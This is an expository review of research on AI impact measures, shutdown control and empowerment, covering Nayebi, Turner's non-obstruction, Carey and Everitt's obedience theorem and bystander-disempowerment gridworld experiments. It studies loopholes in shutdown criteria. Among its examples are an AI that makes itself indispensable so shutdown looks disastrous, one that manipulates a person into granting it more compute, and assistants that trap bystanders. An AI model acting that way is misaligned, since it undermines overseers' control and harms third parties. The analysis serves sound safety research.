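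The upper limit on the probability of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It is a product of several factors, including the size of the errors. At a γ of 0.09, another factor is 1 for one round, about 136 for three and about 16,700 for five. An assistant with no errors would never break the rules, but with a learned objective the errors must be tiny for the limit to be useful after a few rounds. In 2025 Nayebi described ways to approximate each term in existing language models with little computation. In the 2026 version, Nayebi is more cautious and acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for such models.

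Whether the proposal covers power given to people depends mainly on its AUP term. This term scores features of the world's state instead of the agent's Q-values, so it can include abilities that belong to someone else. For example, one feature Nayebi suggests is the highest probability with which anything outside the assistant could switch it off within a set number of steps while the assistant does nothing. The term penalizes any change in that probability, up or down.

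This feature is person-anchored, but it covers a single ability and treats everyone other than the assistant as one party. Suppose a safety team controls the switch and the assistant gives that control to the manager. Somebody can still press the switch, so the feature's value stays the same and the assistant isn't penalized for the transfer. The transfer doesn't affect the separate term for keeping the switch working either, because that term depends only on whether the switch would work if a human used it.

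Nayebi's first version, in 2025, defined doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it was, so the assistant could be penalized for something a colleague did independently. The 2026 version improves on this by using the stepwise inaction baseline. The assistant is no longer penalized for other people's choices, but the change doesn't add any of their abilities to the list of features.

The higher-ranked terms don't fill the gap. Deference means waiting for approval, and an operator will probably approve an action that gives the operator more power. Honest advice on how to ruin a competitor gets the full truthfulness score. Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on balance under certain conditions, one of which is that the human stops any action expected to do worse than shutting down. But the game has only one human, and a single task utility determines what counts as worse. If that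 utility leaves out the competitor, the operator has no reason to shut the agent down.

Nayebi argues that a diverse set of features would discourage the assistant from accumulating options, because options that serve one feature conflict with others. A designer could also add features for what particular people can do, such as whether each employee can open the archive. The penalty would then cover the robot's change to the access list. However, the designer would have to list the abilities that matter, and impact measures were supposed to make such lists unnecessary. The penalty also takes priority over the task and counts gains as well as losses, so an assistant that could avoid the change would not propose giving a new employee the access she needed for her job.

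## Measuring what other people could still achieve

A designer can ask how well a person could pursue a wide range of goals, instead of listing particular abilities such as opening the archive. In 2020 Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction, which an AI meets if switching it on leaves a person no less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set. A year later, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed an extra reward, which the agent can trade off against its task, rather than a pass-or-fail test like Turner's.

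### A person's prospects with the AI on and off

Turner's condition is an inequality that must hold for every goal P in a set S:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P(on) is the value the person could expect to obtain for goal P with the AI running, and V_P(off) is the value they could expect without it. Both assume that the person follows pol(P), the plan they would adopt if they had goal P.

Turner illustrates the condition with a small game. A person first decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. The table gives made-up values for three goals the person might have.

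| Person's goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | Value with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pancakes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mostly donuts | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mostly dogs | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that always chooses pancakes raises the first value from 0.6 to 1, but cuts the second to 0.2 and the third to 0.3. One that chooses donuts leaves the first two unchanged and cuts the third to 0.4. One that chooses dogs cuts the first two. Whatever the AI chooses, it obstructs at least one goal, because it has a single policy and the person could have any of the three goals.

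The result changes if the AI can add pancakes to the menu and hand the choice back. The person then gets a value of 1 under all three goals. Turner uses this to explain why people want an AI they can correct. They know their own goal, or can find it out, and if they keep some control they can act on it.

However, correction is only one way to meet the condition. An AI that gave someone a lot of money and then shut itself down would leave that person better able to achieve most goals, even though there would be no AI left to correct. Being correctable also isn't always enough, since an AI might do its damage before anyone could react.

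Turner allowed for small losses so that trivial effects would not count as obstruction, and suggested measuring value over a limited period, such as a year. The set of goals also has to exclude those that any AI would obstruct, such as "no AI is ever activated".

The inequality covers each goal separately, so an AI that satisfies it cannot reduce the person's power, however the average weights the goals in the set. But an AI can fail Turner's test without reducing the person's power. If it raised one attainable utility by 0.5 and lowered another by 0.1, it would fail the test even though the person's average would increase.

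### Skill and manipulation

AUP and relative reachability assume that the agent will follow the best policy available to it. Non-obstruction uses the plan that a particular person would follow, which may be far from the best. If an office replaces its paper room list with a complicated app, a skilled user may book rooms as easily as before while a colleague hardly manages to book any. The best sequence of taps is the same for both, so a measure that assumed they would use the app perfectly would give the same result for each. In an extreme example, Turner suggests that if people were vastly more intelligent than they are, they might lose very little to an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

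Using the person's likely behavior also lets the measure detect manipulation. In Turner's example, someone asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones no matter which color they originally wanted. If the shop sells four colors and the person cares only about getting the right one, the value with the AI off is 1 for each of the four goals. With the AI on, it is 1 for blue and 0 for the rest, so the AI obstructs three of the four goals. A measure that assumed the best policy would miss this, because the person could always have ignored the advice. Honest persuasion doesn't necessarily have the same effect. If the AI points out that the red shoes leak, a person who wants red shoes for dry weather can still buy them.

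Turner doubted that anyone could define manipulation directly, and saw it as an advantage that non-obstruction did not require a definition. But calculating whether an AI is non-obstructive requires predicting how a person would respond to it under every goal in the set. Turner accepted that nobody can compute this, and offered non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from an AI, not as a constraint for an AI to optimise under.

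### A bad default and a missing bystander

An AI can pass the test because the outcome without it would be terrible. If another company is about to release a system that will kill everyone, V_P(off) is close to zero for nearly every goal, so an AI that killed everyone first would not count as obstructive. Turner acknowledged this, but considered a baseline containing a second, disastrous AI silly for conceptual analysis. Turner also acknowledged the opposite case, in which activating a friendly AI accidentally sets off a nuclear bomb. That AI would count as obstructive because the definition concerns actual effects rather than intentions.

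A milder version could be common in practice. If the manager would otherwise buy a scheduling assistant that takes every room, an assistant that takes most of them leaves the team better off than the default would. Whether it counts as obstructing the team depends on whether "off" means no assistant or the one the manager would have bought instead.

Turner also conceded that several systems could each be non-obstructive and still push the world in a bad direction together. For example, small permitted losses could compound. If each system is allowed to reduce a person's attainable utility by 2%, and each starts from the situation the previous one left, fifty systems can reduce it to 36% of its original level.

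A bigger gap, when it comes to transfers of power, is that the game includes only one human, the person who decides whether to switch the AI on. In an office, this is normally the operator. If a manager operates a scheduling assistant that gives them first claim on every room, the manager is no less able to achieve any goal, so the assistant passes. The team's loss isn't part of the inequality.

Applying the inequality to everyone affected would rule out almost any useful assistant when rooms are scarce, because the assistant can get someone an extra room only by taking it from someone else. It would also rule out any change that set one person back by more than the permitted loss, even if the change only stopped that person from controlling others. For example, if the manager's set of goals includes keeping the team out of the archive, an AI that lets the team in would count as obstructing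 the manager.

Turner gives the example of an AI that helps people with most goals but prevents torture. It obstructs anyone who wants to torture, so it can pass only if the designer leaves torture out of the set. To choose the set, the designer therefore has to decide which of a person's abilities deserve protection, and the inequality does not specify them.

### Collman's objection

Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, argued that non-obstruction can lock in existing advantages. Collman expected people to become very good at pursuing goals even without the AI, and feared that they might pursue the wrong goal. In his deliberately silly example, humanity rushes into a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles and later regrets it. V_P(off) is extremely high for that goal, and a non-obstructive AI has to match it, even if accepting slightly less would bring large gains for every other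 goal people might turn out to have. The rule ranks a gain of 1 for one goal and nothing for the rest above a loss of 1 for that goal and a gain of 10 for each of the others.

Collman thought such an AI might even take irreversible steps to secure the hairstyle utopia, because it would foresee that people would otherwise change their minds. It might also have to withhold useful information. For example, people might be following a plan that is ideal for goal Q but only 40% as good as it could be for goal P, without yet knowing which goal they really have. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. If telling people about this plan would lead them to adopt it, the AI may not tell them under the strict inequality.

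Turner replied that V_P(off) measures, separately for each goal, what people would achieve with the AI off if they had that goal and tried their hardest, rather than describing the single future that would follow if the AI stayed off. People who wanted something other than 1980s hairstyles would pursue that instead, and Turner expected them to do reasonably well. Collman answered that people can try their hardest and still fail catastrophically, and that the inequality guarantees them nothing if an AI overestimates their competence. The AI could leave them in a situation where only a very skilled person could avoid disaster.

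Turner accepted that the condition preserves whatever peaks already exist, but regarded it as a minimum that a broadly empowering AI would far exceed. He later suggested a margin, so that the AI must preserve at least 98% of the value for each goal. That would let the AI reveal the better plan, since Q loses only 1%, and Collman agreed that it would resolve the likely cases.

The margin helps much less when one person already has an advantage at other people's expense. If the manager would get nine of ten rooms without the assistant, a fair division would leave the manager far more than 2% worse off. When non-obstruction applies to everyone, it protects the distribution of power that exists when the AI is introduced, however it came about.

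### What non-obstruction implies about shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved how non-obstruction relates to control over an off-switch. In their model, an AI first acts in ways that may influence a person. The person then decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI decides whether to comply. A separate variable records whether the AI and all its subagents have really stopped. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

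- **Obedience:** the AI always shuts down if the person requests it, including in situations where the person would not normally do so.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be worse off if the AI continues.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

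An AI that is obedient and cautious, and makes sure that the person is vigilant, never gives that person a negative expected utility.

Carey and Everitt test for non-obstruction by imagining that the person's values change and that the person's behavior changes accordingly. For every change in a chosen set, the AI must leave the person at least as well off as they would be if it shut down. They prove that when the set contains all changes that do not make the person less vigilant, an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

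One half of the proof is fairly intuitive. A vigilant person will try to stop anything worse than shutdown, and an obedient AI will let them, so the AI isn't obstructive. The other half shows that a single possible lapse is enough to make an AI obstructive. If there is any situation in which the AI would ignore a request, or the person would fail to make a necessary one, the person could have had values that made this situation so bad that the AI would be worse for them than shutdown.

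The theorem distinguishes serving someone's wishes from leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a user in conversation. One policy leaves the user's decision alone and obeys it. A second policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, so that it still shuts down whenever the user, given their original values, would be better off without it. But if the user simply wanted to be obeyed, the second policy's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, so it is obstructive.

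Non-obstruction does not require caution, which leaves a loophole that depends on the baseline. Carey and Everitt compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has already acted, so an AI can pass by making itself indispensable enough that shutting it down would be a disaster. Turner's basic inequality instead compares the AI with never having switched it on. An AI that created a dangerous dependence and left the person worse off than before would fail this version.

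Even an AI with all three properties may manipulate people in some ways if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. The person is better off overall, so a vigilant person need not stop the AI, even though it gained power by deceiving them.

Their model also contains only one human utility function. If the manager holds the off-switch and doesn't care about the team, the manager can be vigilant while the AI takes all the team's rooms. Carey and Everitt recognise that users may make harmful requests, and suggest limiting user control or using some form of democratic control instead. They also propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to the three properties. Applying it exactly would require the person's true utility function, and a designer who had that could just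 tell the AI to maximise it.

### Four ways to count other people's returns

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a probability distribution over what other people value instead of a single true utility function. In their main model, an agent completes its task and stops. Other people or agents then use the same environment, each following a fixed policy. The designer supplies a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. V(s) is the total reward that someone can expect if the agent stops in state s.

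While it works, the agent receives its own reward multiplied by a weight α₁. When it stops in a final state s′, it also receives:

γ × α₂ × F(s′)

The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's returns matter. F combines the value functions in one of three ways, where s₀ is the starting state:

- **Average:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) × V(s′)
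- **Worst case:** F(s′) = min V(s′), taken over every value function with a probability above zero
- **Loss only:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The 2021 version of the work adds a fourth formula, inspired by the idea that a society should be judged by how its worst-off member fares. It gives each person i a separate weight αᵢ and a set of possible value functions Vᵢⱼ, and replaces α₂ × F(s′) with:

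minᵢ αᵢ × Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′)

These formulas can favour different actions. For example, an office agent can finish its work in two ways. Three people each have one value function. The functions are equally likely, and each has a value of 5 at the start.

| Plan | Manager | Ana | Ben | Average | Worst case | Loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5.67 | 3 | 4.33 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 | 5 |

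Plan A comes out better under the average, because the manager gains more than Ben loses. Plan B comes out better under the other two formulas. With equal weights, the worst-off formula agrees with the worst case here, but the two can differ when somebody's goals are uncertain. If Ben had a 10% chance of a goal worth 0 and a 90% chance of one worth 5, the worst case would use the 0, while the worst-off formula would use his average of 4.5.

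The loss-only formula protects Ben only if he has his own value function. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also allow a single value function to represent a whole group. If the designer added the three people's values, the total would rise from 15 to 17 under plan A, and the formula would register no loss.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also ran the test with six agents and a doll, using their first three formulas with α₂ at 10. All three resulting policies took every agent into account, but they differed in which agents they inconvenienced. With the average, the best policy left the doll close to most of the agents. With the worst case, it minimised the distance for the agent furthest from the doll. With the loss-only formula, it left the doll where it had been, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the six.

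The average and worst-case formulas also reward an agent for making people more capable. In one kitchen test, an agent that did not need the oven spent one step turning it on, which saved the next cook two steps. The loss-only formula gives the agent no reason to do this. It also measures losses from the starting state, the baseline that led an agent to take sushi away from a customer. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left better baselines to future work.

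### How the weights divide the costs

The Craft-World experiments measured the effect of changing α₂. In this gridworld, which resembles a simple version of Minecraft, two agents each have to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. Every step carries a 1-point penalty.

In the first experiment, two agents worked one after the other. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key and the second could not make a box. When α₂ was small but positive, the first agent returned the key on its way out, with little or no loss of its own reward. At higher values, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent. This lowered its own reward by more than it raised the second agent's, so their average reward fell.

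Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let both agents work at once. In this version, the first agent's reward at every step includes a weighted share of the reward it expects the other agent to receive. The second agent followed a fixed set of rules. The results fell into three ranges:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
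| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The boundaries follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent use the key first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8, so it is worthwhile only at a weight above 1, where the second agent counts for more than the first. A very small weight was therefore enough to prevent nearly all the harm. Above that level, changing the weight did not improve the combined score and only affected which agent had to wait.

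Giving people different weights can lead an agent to protect one person in a way that leaves another worse off. In another gridworld, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The garden's owner loses 20 points each time someone crosses. The first agent gives itself and the third agent a weight of 1. If it gives the owner a weight of 0, it walks through the garden, and at a weight of 1 it walks around. At a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because stopping the third agent from crossing now counts for 200. The third agent then has to take the longer route. The result depends only on the weights and the size of each person's rewards, not on whether the owner had a right to close the path.

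In the worst-off formula, the effect of a person's weight depends on whether values are positive or negative. When all values are negative, as they are when each step subtracts a point, a larger weight lowers a person's weighted value, so the agent is more likely to help that person. When values are positive, a larger weight makes the agent less likely to help them. If Ana and Ben can each expect 5 points and the designer doubles Ana's weight, her weighted value is 10 and Ben's is 5, so the agent helps Ben. A weight of zero on someone with positive values can make the minimum zero whatever the agent does, leaving it no reason to consider anyone.

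A designer can also choose a negative weight, which rewards the agent for making someone worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that people could use the method this way. An operator who sets the weights can therefore give a bystander the same weight as the operator, no weight, or a negative weight.

### Finding out what other people value

In the experiments, the researchers could easily supply other people's value functions because they could train the other agents first and read off their values. For real settings, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not work out how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions. They warn that an agent with an inaccurate distribution may fail to accommodate people or even harm them.

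A value function also describes what someone is likely to get, which can differ from what they could do. If Ben never visits the archive, locking him out does not lower his expected return. Fixing the policies also requires assumptions about how others will behave, such as how freely the manager will use the right to cancel bookings.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer another version that comes closer to measuring abilities. It rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where people can begin "options", which are skills or tasks that someone can do from certain starting states. In one test, five people might need a key to collect a package. The agent could leave the key in a nearby room open to two of them, a second room open to four, or a distant common area open to all.

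With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in the nearby room. At 5 it used the second room, and it walked to the common area only at 25. Since each person was equally likely to need the key, including the fifth person was worth a fifth of α₂. With α₂ at 5, that person's access was therefore worth one step of the agent's time. This version doesn't require knowing how much anyone values a package, but the designer still has to say which tasks matter and how likely they are.

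*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the same general idea to symbolic planning rather than reinforcement learning. In symbolic planning, a program works out a sequence of actions from explicit rules about what each action does. The paper defines negative side effects by how a plan affects the agency of other agents, and shows how to compute plans that minimise them.

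An agent could also use its own values to estimate another's reward by imagining that the two have swapped places, a method by Bussmann and colleagues that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe. The method needs no separate distribution, but it assumes that both want at least some of the same things. It can also bring back the problem with agent-anchored measures, because a robot that imagines itself in its colleague's place may still assume it can push the trolley out of the doorway.

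Even accurate value functions are hard to combine, because different people's rewards may use different scales. If Ana's values run from 0 to 100 and Ben's from 0 to 10, the average will mostly follow Ana's interests, even though the difference in scale may not reflect who cares more. A designer can adjust the weights to compensate, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate weights may be difficult to find.

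What people can achieve also depends on what they know. If the agent leaves the key in the common area but nobody knows it is there, a value function that assumes they know will overstate what they can achieve. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended an existing method so that an agent could avoid some harmful effects on other people's knowledge and beliefs. The extension worked only in certain cases, and they describe the wider problem as an important challenge.

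## Empowerment, and what happens to bystanders

An agent that protects other people's returns has to know what those people value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not work out how a designer would learn this. Empowerment avoids the problem because it measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next, whatever the person wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Other researchers used it to give artificial agents a motive to explore, and later to have agents help people without guessing their goals. Most of that later work involved one assistant and one person, so it left open what happens to everyone else.

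### Influence in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the input and the states that follow as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the input can carry to the output:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the person's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state a fixed number of steps later. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the person might choose each action. The mutual information I is the difference between two uncertainties:

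I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a visitor stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, an observer who doesn't know her choice has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she will enter, while an observer who knows her choice has none. No other set of probabilities gives a difference larger than these 2 bits, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

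Now suppose an assistant locks two of the doors, and anyone who tries a locked door has to use the open one next to it. The visitor's four actions lead to only two rooms, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The result depends on what counts as an outcome. If she could stay in the hall after trying a locked door, the hall would be a third outcome and her empowerment would be log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, even if waiting there were useless to her.

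*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) notes that when states are separate and countable and nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Chance reduces it. Suppose all four doors are open, but a confusing corridor takes the visitor to the room she chose only 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. She can still end up in any of the four rooms, but her empowerment is about 0.64 bits instead of 2.

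Empowerment differs most clearly from reachability when something else decides where the visitor goes. If a driverless cart carries her to all four rooms in a fixed order, whatever button she presses, she is certain to reach every room. A reachability measure that ignores delay would therefore show no loss, even if the designer computed it for her instead of for the agent. But her empowerment is zero, because the button she presses doesn't affect where she is at any given time.

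One reason Yang and colleagues give for preferring empowerment as a measure of harm to bystanders is that other agents or outside forces can keep a state accessible after a person has lost all influence over it. If the scheduling assistant decided each morning which team got a meeting room, every team might still get one on some days, but their requests would no longer affect which days.

### What a person could do and what they actually do

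The channel capacity uses whichever action probabilities give the highest result, and Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that these are not the probabilities with which the agent acts. Most experiments with assistants instead use the mutual information under the policies that people and assistants actually follow, because it is much easier to estimate from observed behavior. Ji and colleagues call the channel capacity potential empowerment and the mutual information under actual policies effective empowerment.

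If the visitor chooses the first room half the time and splits the rest equally among the other three, her effective empowerment is about 1.79 bits. If she always chooses the first room, it is zero, although her potential empowerment is still 2 bits. An assistant could then lock the other three doors without changing her effective empowerment. Value functions had the same weakness with Ben, who never visited the archive.

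Someone who knows exactly what they want may look powerless, which is a strange result for a measure of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that maximising this kind of information requires random behavior, but people who pursue a goal rationally tend not to behave randomly. Averaging over many people with different goals, or over one person's varying goals, reduces the problem.

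### Helping someone without knowing the goal

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed the measure as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. The robot would try to maintain its own empowerment, its human partner's empowerment and the human's influence over the robot. It would not need to understand human language or conventions. Salge and Polani used simple scenarios to show that the idea could work in principle.

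Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned it into a training method and tested it with people. They added the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

total reward = original reward + c × person's empowerment

In one of their illustrations, a robot operates four doors and does not know which one a person wants to use. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. The robot can increase the person's empowerment by opening B and C, but opening A or D as well does not increase it further.

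Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from their behavior and helps them reach it. They tested both in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. With the person in the centre and only two possible goals, the goal-inferring assistant succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, success fell to 55%. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The empowering assistant succeeded every time without a list of goals, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

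In a second study, 20 people played a game that involved landing a spacecraft at a marked site. They shared the controls with an AI copilot that could not see the site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. To make training fast enough, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a rough substitute, the spread of positions that the craft reached in ten random trials. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot made the craft more stable but gave them less control over its side thrusters. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft in a controlled hover, which prevented it from landing.

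*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a simpler quantity called choice. One version counts the states another agent can reach within a set number of steps, and another measures how varied its future states are. A helper can estimate these by watching the other agent, without knowing its possible actions or having a simulator. In one test, a door stood between the other agent and an apple, and only the helper could operate the door's switch.

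If nothing is random, this variety equals the mutual information between the agent's actions and its future states. Otherwise, it also includes variety the agent did not cause. A helper could raise the score by acting unpredictably, so Franzmeyer and colleagues measured only the variety that remained once the helper's actions were known. Randomness from other sources still counted, so the visitor in the confusing corridor would score higher for choice than for influence.

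*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger environments. Neural networks learn to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's current action, and the difference between the two predictions shows how much the action affects those states. The assistant earns more reward when that effect is larger.

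They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated human rather than real people. The simulated human had learned by imitating recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with an assistant using the method, 69.3 with one that acted at random and 5.1 with one using Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7, in the same order.

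### Language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over the program at that moment, because the next characters are nearly certain. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

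The assistant was trained on existing solutions to programming problems, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimated how probable the rest of the text was, and the assistant learned to write the longest continuation that was still probable enough. This method requires no human ratings, but it relies on several approximations, including using the unpredictability of the text as a rough upper limit on how much a programmer's next action could affect the program.

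In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, so part of the preference may have been for shorter suggestions. But in separate tests with simulated programmers, it produced more correct programs than models with limits of 10 or 20 tokens. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues did not measure effects on anyone else who might use the code.

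*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same mathematics to measure the influence of AI agents themselves. It estimates this influence from text records of agents playing games, browsing websites and using software tools, and finds that it correlates strongly with average task performance. The measure could help people notice that an agent is gaining influence, but it does not measure what the agent's users or bystanders can do.

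### Influence over things that don't matter

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who has three time steps and one of four possible goals. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step, the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of states, so the person's empowerment is 9 bits.

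Another assistant disables the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals. The person can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives only 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised potential empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches, and adding more switches would raise the score further.

Effective empowerment ranks these two assistants correctly if the person is equally likely to have each of the four goals. Someone pursuing a goal has no reason to touch the switches, so the first assistant gives them an effective empowerment of zero. With the second assistant, they act differently depending on their goal and produce four different outcomes, so their effective empowerment is 2 bits.

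But neither version is affected by mislabeled controls. If somebody swapped the signs on the visitor's four doors, each door would still lead to a different room and her empowerment would still be 2 bits, although she would keep ending up in the wrong place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit an earlier study of assistive interfaces with the similar observation that randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change the information between a user's commands and the next state. Non-obstruction would reflect the loss because it uses what the person would actually achieve for each goal.

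Myers and colleagues identify conditions under which effective empowerment does guarantee some success. Their theorem has the form:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. For a given β, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward. The theorem requires that the calculation covers a long enough period, that every state can be reached, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly across all states. The last condition is the most doubtful, because most people care about a few outcomes and are indifferent to many others. Ji and colleagues prove a related guarantee for potential empowerment in worlds with finitely many states, and show that a highly empowered position may not help with new tasks if some kinds of goal are much more likely than others.

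Myers and colleagues also note that achieving a goal can reduce empowerment. A family with a child has fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. They warn that developers must decide whose empowerment to increase, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that disempowers someone, such as a political opponent. Even with the sign unchanged, an assistant could disempower a bystander because its reward doesn't include that person.

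### A bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues studied this possibility. They first add up a person's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × empowerment at step t]

Here π is the assistant's policy. They then compare the bystander's total under the trained assistant with the total under a reference assistant:

D = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The user and the bystander follow the same rules of behavior in both cases, so the difference comes from the assistant. Its training reward includes only the user's empowerment, and the researchers measure the bystander's empowerment after training.

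They also prove a theorem about when this loss occurs. It concerns what they call local tradeoff actions. Compared with the reference assistant, such an action raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are above zero. Let η be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses these actions, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The theorem states:

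if η × δ_B > ε, then D > 0

For example, suppose each of these actions reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and the trained assistant takes ten more of them than the reference assistant would. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from the extra actions. If the assistant's other behavior restores no more than 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall.

The proof mostly consists of adding up terms. The user's gain helps identify the actions but does not appear in the inequality, and ε already covers anything that might offset the loss. The theorem therefore explains how a bystander can lose even when the assistant's objective is not hostile, but it gives no reason to expect such actions to be common. Yang and colleagues describe one situation that produces them, in which the assistant can close a passage that the bystander needs and closing it benefits the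 user.

### Four hundred small worlds

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5 × 5 gridworlds, to find out how often bystanders lose influence. The gridworlds contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander take the shortest route to their goals. Each receives 1 point on reaching a goal, which then reappears elsewhere.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. For every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The paper's appendix, however, describes the second assistant as knowing the goal. The reference assistant chose its actions at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

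| What the assistant can do | Empowering assistant | Goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the assistants that had to walk around, the differences between the two objectives were small and could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Both assistants faced the same layouts, so the layout alone cannot explain whether the bystander lost influence.

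The rate fell from 56% to 31% when an empowering assistant could move any box from anywhere, so greater ability did not always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant was less likely to obstruct the bystander because it had more ways to help the user.

In one of the layouts with the greatest losses, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user approached. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

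In the corner case, the result depends on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the same behavior would not have reduced the bystander's influence. The 27% to 96% range therefore describes how often a trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than a random one did, not how often the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

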